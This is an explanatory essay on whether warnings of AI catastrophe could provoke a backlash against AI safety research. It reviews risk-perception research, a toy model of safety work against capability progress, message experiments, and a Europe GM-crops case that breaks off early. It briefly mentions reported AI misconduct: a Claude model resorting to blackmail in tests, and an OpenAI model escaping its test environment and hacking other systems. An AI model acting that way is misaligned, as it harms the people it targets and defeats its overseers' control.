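# Could warnings of AI catastrophe provoke a backlash that harms safety research?

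## How warnings could harm the research they are meant to support

AI safety research aims to find, measure or reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. It includes alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and evaluation (testing what a model can do and how it behaves). Capabilities research, a much larger field, aims to make AI systems able to do more. Many safety researchers, and some heads of the companies that build advanced AI, think it could kill very many people or end human control of events. Both groups have said so in open letters, interviews and testimony to legislatures. "Catastrophe messaging" here means public warnings of this kind.

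Warnings of AI catastrophe are meant partly to win support for safety research, but it is hard to control what people will direct their fear at. People who come to see AI as a mortal danger may want less of everything connected with it, including safety research, because safety researchers work on the same models, often for the same companies, as the people who make the models stronger. Or they may turn their anger on those who gave the warnings, which could also harm the research.

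### From a warning to a laboratory

A warning can harm safety research in this way only if three things happen in sequence. The warning must change how people who hear it view AI. That change must then lead to a law, a budget decision, a donor's decision or a company policy. Finally, the resulting measure must hinder safety research, not just capabilities research.

The evidence is stronger for some steps in this chain than for others. On the step from perception to politics, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development and to support outright bans. People who trusted the government more tended to support regulation, while those who trusted AI companies more tended to oppose it. These correlations come from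 a single date and don't show whether warnings caused people to see more risk. Public support for a ban also may not lead to a law.

People who hear a warning also already have opinions about AI. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 for *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* and linked concern about AI to gender, trust in science, experience with tools like ChatGPT, and the choice between precaution and unrestricted innovation. One speech or open letter will not change many of these factors. Survey answers are little help in predicting what a political response would target, because a respondent can want AI slowed and have no view on whether researchers should keep testing it for dangers.

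A backlash against warnings of AI catastrophe can have different targets. In a backlash against the technology, the public or politicians turn on AI itself and may restrict all research on it; European opposition to genetically modified crops is the usual comparison. In a backlash against the warners, AI keeps its supporters and the hostility goes to the people and organisations that issue warnings or study the danger, as in the 2026 attacks on METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates AI incidents. Listeners may also disengage without hostility, out of fatalism, disbelief or boredom, a risk familiar to psychologists who study fear appeals (messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat).

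The same warning can provoke hostility to AI, hostility to the warners, and disengagement in different audiences, with very different effects on research. Hostility to AI itself will probably slow both capabilities and safety research. Hostility to the warners does not slow capabilities research, and even speeds it up if politicians come to see every safety rule as the warners' project. Disengagement leaves safety researchers with the support they already have, but they lose the chance to gain more.

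Money is the most visible thing that safety researchers can lose, but they can also lose staff if students and engineers avoid a field that their friends find sinister or ridiculous. Outside researchers depend on companies for access to the most advanced models, and a company that feels attacked can withdraw that access without any change in the law. Safety researchers also often produce dangerous behaviour on purpose in order to study it, for instance by training a small model to deceive, and a clumsy rule against dangerous AI might stop that experiment before it stopped a commercial product. Laboratories may be less willing to publish alarming results if they expect headlines and subpoenas to follow. Researchers may also lose credibility, so that officials discount their published findings because of who wrote them, a harm that a count of grants and salaries would miss.

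### Who does the research and who pays

The companies that build advanced AI do a large share of the safety research. Universities, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and independent nonprofits do most of the rest.

The nonprofits rely on a small circle of donors. Redwood Research, which investigated a breach by OpenAI's AI agents in 2026, runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The money came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder with roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists the other important sources: employees of the leading AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who is also the main donor behind Coefficient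 Giving.

Most of this wealth depends on the value of AI companies. Employees hold shares in their companies, and Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI too. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of safety funding would come once AI companies listed on the stock market (Anthropic had done so by the time Chen published in late November). A backlash against AI could therefore shrink safety budgets by lowering share prices, even if nobody opposed safety research. Chen asked how likely the companies were to lose 80% of their value within two years, and one of the people he consulted thought the chance "not that low". Another thought it might not matter much, since safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That reply is reasonable if the crash reflects a real slowdown, but not if share prices collapse while AI research continues elsewhere.

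Some support can come only from AI companies. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its own Tinker service, for work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The field is short of founders as well as money. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a public appeal for founders, on the grounds that critical problems in the field have no owner. If a hostile climate deterred potential founders, safety research could shrink even when donors had plenty to spend.

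### What research on risk perception adds

Psychologists and geographers had studied public fear of technology for decades before anyone worried about AI warnings. Three of their ideas recur in the historical cases.

The oldest research comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues, who asked people to score many hazards on the same scales and looked for patterns in the scores. They called this the psychometric approach. For *Rating the Risks*, they had members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a civic club and professional risk experts rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The League members and the students rated nuclear power the riskiest, but the experts placed it much lower. The experts' judgments closely followed the best estimates of annual deaths from each hazard, while lay judgments followed them only moderately.

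The researchers then asked each group to rate the hazards on nine qualities, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether a mishap is likely to be fatal. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad extreme on all nine. For the League members and the students, ratings of dread and lethality, combined with their estimates of deaths in a normal year and a disastrous year, predicted overall risk judgments almost perfectly. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous. The leading technical study of the time estimated 3,300 prompt deaths from the worst credible accident.

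Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1981), in *Perceived risk*, then applied such findings to forecasting the public's response to nuclear power. By *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic had reduced the many qualities to two main dimensions. One is dread risk, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other is unfamiliarity, the sense that a hazard is new, that its effects are hard to observe, and that scientists seem not to understand it.

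Warnings of catastrophe place AI at the far end of both scales. If people accept that description, their view of AI should come to resemble the League members' view of nuclear power, and a reassuring expert estimate of yearly deaths should do little to change it. But the near-perfect prediction applies to differences between hazards, such as why nuclear power ranks above swimming. It does not show which people a given warning will frighten or for how long, and the groups in the study were not a sample of the American public.

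The second idea, the social amplification of risk, concerns what happens after individuals form a judgment. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. It treats news of a hazard as a signal that passes through a series of stations, each of which strengthens, weakens or changes it. These stations include the scientist who first assesses the risk, news media, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends. Heavy coverage, dramatic details and loaded symbols strengthen the signal. Open dispute among experts also strengthens it, at least where people are already afraid, so a vigorous rebuttal of AI warnings could increase public fear instead of calming it.

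The effects then spread outward. In the 1980s Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a soft cheese, because of bacterial contamination. French rivals were delighted until worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by over 25%. Buyers had reacted to the cheese's name rather than to the bacteria. Safety researchers face the same problem as the French cheesemakers, because most people outside the field see "AI research" as a single category. Kasperson and colleagues called their scheme a fledgling framework and left open whether it would ever predict which new risks would cause an uproar.

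When this reaction lasts, it becomes stigma, a mark of danger or disgrace that makes people avoid everything linked to a technology, whatever its actual risk. *Coping with Stigma* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1999) recounts that the word once referred to marks on people. Robin Gregory, James Flynn and Slovic helped to extend it to technologies, places and products. Their standard example is Alar, a chemical that apple growers used to regulate growth. In spring 1989 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that Alar could cause cancer, based on animal studies that used very high doses. Millions of Americans stopped buying apples. *Stigma Happens* (Slovic, Flynn and Gregory, 1994) estimates that the wholesale price fell by about a third and that revenue fell by over $100 million, roughly 10% of the year's total.

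Kunreuther and Slovic suspect that CBS had no wish to harm apple growers and only wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to act against Alar. If so, the case is close to the one that AI safety researchers fear, with a warning about one practice and a bill for a whole trade. (The growers did stop using Alar soon after the broadcast, so the warning also worked.)

Stigma is not always bad. Kunreuther and Slovic point out that a restaurant with filthy kitchens deserves it, and a stigma on careless AI developers might send talented people towards safety work. But Kunreuther and Slovic also note that studies of risk can themselves create stigma. Toxicologists can report the same test results either as a small lifetime probability of cancer or as a dose far below the lowest harmful one, and the probability frightens people more. Similarly, when AI evaluators publish a finding that a model can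 help with a cyberattack, the document is both safety research and a warning, so nobody can cleanly separate the research from the messaging.

### A worked example

Suppose a backlash does slow AI research. Whether safety suffers depends on how the slowdown divides between safety and capabilities, and a little arithmetic makes this plain. Let *s* be the amount of safety work done per year, *c* the yearly rate of capability progress, and *L* the distance from today's AI to some dangerous level. AI reaches that level after *L/c* years, so the safety work finished by then is

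*s* × (*L/c*).

Take *s* = 1 and *L/c* = 10 years, which gives a total of 10.

| What the reaction does | Safety work per year | Years until level *L* | Total safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cuts both rates by 20% | 0.8 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Cuts capabilities by 20%, safety by 10% | 0.9 | 12.5 | 11.25 |
| Cuts safety alone by 30% | 0.7 | 10 | 7 |

A backlash that cuts safety and capabilities research by the same percentage does not hurt safety on this measure, because safety researchers work more slowly but have more time. Safety gains if capabilities research is cut by a larger percentage and loses if safety research is, so the target of the hostility matters a great deal. A backlash against the technology could produce any of the first three rows, or a worse result if safety research is easier to stop. A backlash against the people giving the warnings would more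 likely produce the last row. If the response is disengagement, the total stays at 10.

Some of the safety work at risk in a backlash may exist only because of earlier warnings, so the harm should also be measured against the level of *s* without any warnings. If years of warnings about catastrophe had raised *s* from 1 to 1.5 and a backlash then cut it by 30%, *s* would be 1.05, still slightly higher than if no one had given warnings.

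The formula leaves out safety work that needs frontier models, the most advanced in existence. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in systems close to *L*, in which case nobody can study it before those systems exist. Two and a half extra years would help this work a lot if they came at that point, but if they came early, during a halt at today's level, they would help only research that can be done with today's models.

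The calculation also leaves out development that moves abroad. The relevant *c* is that of whoever reaches *L* first. Suppose a backlash in the leading country cuts both kinds of research there by 20%, and a foreign rival with no safety programme had been advancing 10% more slowly than the leader. The rival now reaches *L* first, after about 11.1 years instead of the leader's 12.5. Safety work in the leading country proceeds at 0.8 a year and totals only about 8.9 by then, so the evenly shared cut that looked harmless in the table now reduces the safety work done in time.

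This calculation counts a unit of safety work the same whether or not anybody uses it, so it leaves out damage to credibility. The numbers are also invented. No one has measured *s* or *c* in comparable units, and the historical cases can at best suggest which of the two falls more.

### The choice of cases

Those cases are genetically modified crops, recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from one organism into another), nuclear power, nanotechnology, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. People who argue about AI warnings cite them because each involved a fight, which makes them a biased sample. People rarely write histories of warnings that led to sensible precautions or to nothing. Kasperson and colleagues noted that the public took little interest in radon gas in homes, driving without seat belts, and aflatoxins (potent carcinogens) in peanut butter, though all were well-documented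 dangers. Nobody arguing about AI cites radon as a lesson. The famous cases therefore cannot show how often warnings lead to a backlash, and a reader who goes through several in a row will tend to overestimate it. They are better evidence of which research a reaction hit once it had begun.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction. When a researcher decides not to propose an experiment, or a student chooses another field, the decision leaves no record. Historians can therefore count cancelled reactors and uprooted crops far more easily than safety studies that were never done.

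When a technology loses public support after a warning, the warning may not be the cause, because accidents, costs or distrust of its makers can have the same effect. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, for example, did more harm to the American nuclear industry than most speeches could. A similar problem of inference arose in a dispute over nuclear sites. A paper by Metz argued that people's stated fear of these sites did not show up in where they lived or did business, and that the economy of Las Vegas had kept growing despite plans for a nuclear waste repository in Nevada. *Stigma Happens*, by Slovic and colleagues, replied that growth proves nothing unless someone works out how the city would have done without the plans. Likewise, a safety programme that shrank after a frightening warning might have shrunk anyway, and finding out requires looking at what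 else was happening to the technology at the time.

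## Experiments on how readers respond to AI catastrophe warnings

Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing at random who reads a warning. With enough participants, those who read it and those who don't will be alike in other respects, so a difference in their later answers comes from the text. But the setting is artificial. Participants read a few headlines or pages, usually alone and for pay, and answer questions within the hour. Outside an experiment, people encounter a warning over months, mixed up with rebuttals, jokes and other news.

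### Concern about catastrophe and concern about present harms

The largest experiments tested critics' common complaint that talk of extinction makes the public care less about harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

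Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines, and a control group read nothing. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to human existence, another's were about its present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in how dramatic the prose was. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how much it would matter.

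Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently, and in the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points on the capability scale. The second experiment produced the result that best fits the critics' complaint. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

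A warning does change how people see AI, which is the first step by which it could affect safety research, but a quarter of a point is a small change. The experiments provide much less evidence about the later steps. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for AI policies, feelings towards AI and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article analyses only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, accepts their finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats funding, expertise and regulators' attention as separate questions. A few officials and donors decide those matters, and nobody has run the experiment on such people.

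### The "Doomsday" packet

Longer reading produced a clearer shift that bears more directly on safety research. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. They gave Americans with no background in computer science seven or eight pages to read, with a quiz after each article to check that they had read it. Four of the packets were neutral explainers about language models or recommendation systems, with or without human-like wording ("how they think"). The wording made almost no difference to readers' views of AI.

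The researchers included a fifth packet, named "Doomsday", to check that an hour's reading could change anybody's mind at all. It contained excerpts from the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an account by the AI company Anthropic of tests in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail. After excluding people who did poorly on the quiz, Hou and colleagues had 97 readers of this packet and 718 of the others.

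The Doomsday readers became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 36.87, and took a less positive view of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of 147,324. A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how well each predicts the data:

BF = p(data | opinions shifted) / p(data | opinions did not shift).

A value of 36.87 means that the answers are about 37 times more probable if there was a real average shift than if there was none. A reader who first thought the two equally likely would now put the odds of a real shift at 37 to 1, or about 97%. A sceptic who started at ten to one against would now put them at 3.7 to 1 in favour, or about 79%. By convention, values above 10 count as strong evidence, and those between one third and 3 are inconclusive.

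The evidence for a change is strong, but the change itself is modest. Average confidence in testing fell by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, from 2.17 to 1.85, and the rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40. Both drops are smaller than the half point that Hou and colleagues took as a small but meaningful effect on these scales when they set up the calculation.

The measure of confidence also has a flaw. Before the reading, participants answered questions about whether testing can eliminate flaws, prevent hacking and keep people from harm. Afterwards, they answered questions about whether it can prevent malicious use, false statements and unexpected outcomes. Everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the second set described harder tasks for testing, a person could score lower on it without changing their opinion, and the Bayes factor cannot distinguish that from a change of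 mind.

Readers of the neutral packets answered the same two sets of questions, so their answers can be compared with those of the other readers. The table shows the average change in each group, from the raw results in the paper's appendix.

| Packet | Confidence in safety testing | Positive view of AI's effect on society | Agreement that humans may lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | +0.18 | +0.13 | −0.29 |
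| Language models, plain wording | +0.27 | +0.13 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | +0.16 | +0.10 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | +0.13 | +0.05 | −0.69 |
| Doomsday | −0.32 | −0.40 | −0.14 |

Confidence in testing rose in all four neutral groups, by 0.19 on average. Either the second set of questions drew slightly more hopeful answers, or the explainers were reassuring. Either way, the change of questions cannot explain the fall among the Doomsday readers. The gap between them and everyone else is about half a point, which is larger than their own before-and-after change. The question about society was the same both times, so this problem does not affect that result.

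Without a control group, the before-and-after comparison in the last column would be misleading. The Doomsday readers seem to have become slightly less worried about losing control of AI after reading eight pages on the danger, though the Bayes factor for that outcome was inconclusive. But the second set of statements was more extreme (one was that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off), and agreement dropped much further in the other groups. The Doomsday readers ended up about 0.2 points more worried than readers of the language-model packets and about 0.6 points more worried than readers of the recommendation packets. These subtractions are rough, since Hou and colleagues did not report a formal test of the Doomsday group against the rest.

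Testing is a branch of safety research, so the fall in confidence is the closest experiments have come to showing that a warning can damage the field's standing. Its practical meaning is unclear, because someone who decides that tests can't make AI safe might conclude that money spent on them is wasted, that AI should be banned, or that researchers need far more money to produce better tests. Oddly, two of the three articles that lowered confidence came from organisations that do safety research, and readers of Anthropic's article apparently lost some faith in testing after reading about tests that had caught models misbehaving.

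The packet made participants more pessimistic about AI but did not seem to make them blame developers more. Hou and colleagues had them rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various mishaps, and the data favoured no change in the developer's share by about 3 to 1. The study tested 97 people in one sitting, drawn from a pool that was younger and more Democratic than the country.

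### Newcomers at a lecture and dissenters from a statement

A live audience's views shifted in the same direction as those of Hou's readers. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke to about 180 people at Harvard. He gave a 13-minute talk, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics educator who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

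Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answers. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them.

Prior knowledge made the biggest difference. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 percentage points. Among those who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

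This was not a randomised experiment, and one of its two authors was measuring the effect of his own talk. The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with a frightening title, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The survey was also poorly suited to detecting a backlash, because forty people answered the first round but not the second, and anyone whom the talk had bored or annoyed was more likely to be among them.

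The priority question repeated word for word a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. Agreement depends heavily on who is asked. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement, and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which about 40% did.

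People's reasons for rejecting the CAIS statement on AI are more informative for this question. In an earlier survey, 59% of Americans had agreed with the statement and 26% had disagreed. For the follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample whether they agreed and why, then sorted the explanations of the 31.2% who disagreed into themes.

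Of the dissenters, 36% thought that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. 23.4% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought it was not yet a threat. One of them concluded that the danger was far off because Siri could not reliably take dictation, an objection that is weaker now than it was in 2023. 8.8% trusted that humans would stay in control, 8.8% pointed to AI's benefits, and 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

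These are reasons to disengage, mostly disbelief and a sense that the matter can wait. Anger at the people who signed the statement is not among the themes. Rethink Priorities suggested that comparing AI to nuclear war might provoke a backlash, because many dissenters objected to the comparison, but noted that these people might still consider AI a large risk and support action on it. Some dissenters said that AI needed careful monitoring, though they didn't think it would kill everyone.

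### Whether extinction messages move people to act

Campaigners worry more about indifference than about hostility. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that warning of extinction is the wrong message, but its evidence is very uneven in quality.

An October 2025 experiment tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. They did this 15 times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. Jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst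 theme for most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Participants had to choose between messages, so the results only rank them, and the message in last place might still persuade people. The study had no comparison group that saw no message, so it provides no evidence that extinction messages do harm. It also used only three messages per theme, so one unpopular message could lower a whole theme's ranking. A line about an AI therapist did this to mental health, and the same could have happened to existential risk. Participants said what would make them act, but the researchers did not check whether they did.

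The paper then attributes the ranking to three psychological tendencies: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers that have no link to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they took these explanations from other fields and have no direct evidence that they apply to AI. The first draws on terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of death defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview. In *Many Labs 4*, published in 2022, Richard Klein and colleagues at 17 laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments with 1,550 participants and could not reproduce the result.

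The paper also cites Google searches for "AI extinction", which peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but were very low even at their peak. News of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots produced much larger spikes. Search counts follow the news, as the paper acknowledges, and show what people were curious about more than what they would support.

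The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote *From catastrophic to concrete* with the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, and Blue State, a campaign agency. All three had a stake in the subject, since they have reason to believe that better messages will mobilise the public. But their interest does not obviously favour the result they got. The paper describes its writers as people who were moved to act by early warnings of mortal danger, so they were reporting that their own side's main argument performs badly.

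A randomized trial in Britain had similar results. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the research group Social Change Lab tested 3,467 adults in March 2026 and scored AI harms by how willing people were to act after reading about them. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured behavior as well as stated intentions. The essay does not break down the signatures by harm.

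Social Change Lab was also studying how to campaign. In its funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it sought $52,750 to find framings that would increase mobilisation and promised to advise at least two AI advocacy organisations. Researchers who design such studies want to know which message wins supporters, and they have little reason to measure how many opponents it creates.

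Research on warnings has itself provoked some hostility toward the people who give them. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an essay in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, is a small example. It objects to organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI, and cites a large test by a British group. Its author is pleased that the extinction argument has largely failed and credits the AI community with beating it back.

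Even the claim that the public has stopped paying attention is poorly supported. The forum essay reports a Seismic Foundation survey in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, describe it as steady at around 60% in various polls. Those figures probably come from differently worded questions, and a trend that depends so much on wording is weak evidence.

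Campaigners may be able to warn about both catastrophe and everyday harms. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to what they heard. The account that won over all four groups started with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described a recent case in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small and Engagious had no control group, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that warnings of catastrophe do not repel listeners when more familiar problems come first.

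### Threat, efficacy and fear

Researchers have argued about frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly ones about smoking, dental care, seat belts and disease. In 1992 the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which became one of the leading theories. It describes two judgments a listener makes, one after the other.

Listeners first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. Those who judge it to be small ignore the message. Those who take it seriously go on to judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response works and whether they can carry it out. If they believe both, they act to reduce the danger. If not, they manage their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger, or decide that the speaker is trying to manipulate them.

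That last reaction looks like an individual version of a backlash against the people giving the warnings, and AI warnings seem likely to provoke it. A smoker warned about lung cancer can quit, whereas a citizen warned about extinction can sign a petition or write to a legislator but has little reason to think that either will change what AI labs do. The Doomsday packet may have made this worse by making readers feel more threatened and less confident in testing, one of the few responses available. Hou's readers did not respond with denial, but they answered questions minutes after reading, too soon to have started avoiding the subject.

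Fear appeals have worked better overall than this theory would suggest. *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined results from 127 articles, with 248 independent samples and 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to put a typical member of the frightened group ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message included a statement about efficacy, when it described the danger as severe and likely, and when it asked for a single action instead of a lasting habit. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

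A stricter 2013 meta-analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues was less favourable. It included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour, and few studies qualified. In those, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. The two analyses differ on how much a warning achieves when it offers no remedy, but neither shows that such a warning reliably makes people do the opposite of what they were asked.

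Both meta-analyses also define "backfire" in a way that misses the danger to safety research. They count a fear appeal about smoking as backfiring if people smoke more or think better of cigarettes, but they don't measure whether people also come to distrust cancer researchers. By that standard, the broadcast about Alar would be a success because frightened people avoided the chemical, and the apple growers' losses would not be counted. The meta-analyses make it unlikely that warnings of AI catastrophe lead people to view dangerous AI more favorably, but they cannot rule out harm to third parties such as safety researchers.

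### Dire messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI than smoking is, because the danger is collective and one person can do almost nothing to reduce it. Some researchers have claimed that dire messages about climate change backfire.

Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole made an early version of the argument in *"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009). Their participants in Britain found alarming images of climate change hard to ignore, but the images also tended to make the problem feel distant and too big for them to affect. This closely resembles the disengagement Witte's model describes, though the research was small-scale and largely qualitative.

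In one of the experiments in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer had 97 Berkeley students read an article on global warming that ended either with devastating consequences or with possible solutions. Students who believed strongly that the world is just, so that people generally get what they deserve, became more sceptical about global warming after the bleak ending. Feinberg and Willer argued that a catastrophe that harms innocent children contradicts this belief, and that it is easier to doubt the catastrophe than to give up the belief. If AI warnings had a similar effect, people who trust that society usually turns out all right would disbelieve them. But the whole paper had fewer than 150 participants, and the effect depended on how strongly readers believed in a just world.

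Later studies have not supported a general rule against bleak messages. In 2020 Brandi Morris and colleagues reported three studies in which climate appeals with pessimistic endings made people see more risk and more likely to think that their own actions mattered. This is nearly the opposite of the fatalism that O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole had described. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found in 2016 that a hopeful message about progress in cutting emissions weakened people's motivation to act, because it made the danger seem smaller.

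The largest test by far came in 2024, when Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tried 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention presented alarming facts about climate change to stir up negative emotion. It increased sharing of climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, but only by 2.6%. The most demanding outcome was a tedious task that paid for real trees. None of the interventions increased the effort people put into it, and several reduced it.

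This pattern fits the AI results fairly well. Frightening messages spread, so they may add to the social amplification that Kasperson and colleagues described, but they change policy views much less and do little to prompt action that takes effort. For safety researchers, the more likely disappointment is a warning that reaches millions of people but does very little for their field.

### Support for safety research

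None of these experiments measured whether people think governments or donors should spend more on AI safety research, or how much they trust safety researchers. Hou came closest by asking what tests can achieve, but didn't ask whether anyone should fund them. Petition studies have a similar limit, because someone who signs a petition for AI regulation may want more safety research or may want all AI laboratories shut.

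This would not be difficult to measure. Researchers could show some people a catastrophe warning and others a neutral text, then have everyone divide a sum of money among making AI more capable, making it safer, and something unrelated. They could ask separately about trust in safety researchers at universities and at AI companies, and repeat the questions a month later. They could also measure behavior as well as opinions, as Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) did by counting signatures on Change.org petitions in an experiment about AI and jobs, with 11,418 respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy.

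One experiment outside AI safety suggests how such a study might turn out. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 333 Americans spend about six minutes using an AI system to help them write a story in which they waited 14 months for an appointment because of cuts to the training of medical specialists. A second group read a story about a girl cured by a new cancer treatment, and a third used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. Writing about their own delayed care made people feel closer to the issue, by 0.36 standard deviations compared with the second group and 0.80 compared with the third.

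Support for science funding rose by only 0.16 standard deviations compared with the cancer story and 0.10 compared with the irrelevant writing, and the second increase was not statistically significant. A parallel experiment with 894 people on cyberattacks against satellites made the danger feel closer by similar amounts, but support for policy rose much more, by 0.54 and 0.67 standard deviations. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected bigger effects on that topic because it is less polarised. They also changed the policy questions between the two experiments, so the topic may not explain the whole difference.

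Support for funding AI safety research could follow the pattern of either topic. People in the first experiment were slow to support research funding, even when its absence had become vivid to them. But AI safety research was, until recently, an obscure technical matter on which few people had taken sides, and in the science experiment the method worked better on people who knew little about the issue. Their support for funding rose by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the cancer story, while support among people who knew more did not rise.

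## Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europe's dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops has lasted thirty years, and officials counted field trials for most of that time, so it shows what public hostility does to research over a much longer period than an experiment on warnings, which lasts about an hour. Breeders make GM crops by inserting or altering genes directly, most often so that the plant survives a weedkiller or produces its own insecticide. Biologists had argued about the safety of gene-splicing in the 1970s, but most Europeans first heard that they might be eating its products in 1996, just after a food scandal had badly damaged their trust in regulators.

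### From mad cow to "mad soya"

In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. The first cargoes of GM soybeans from the United States reached Europe that autumn. On 1 November the French newspaper *Libération* warned on its front page of "mad soya".

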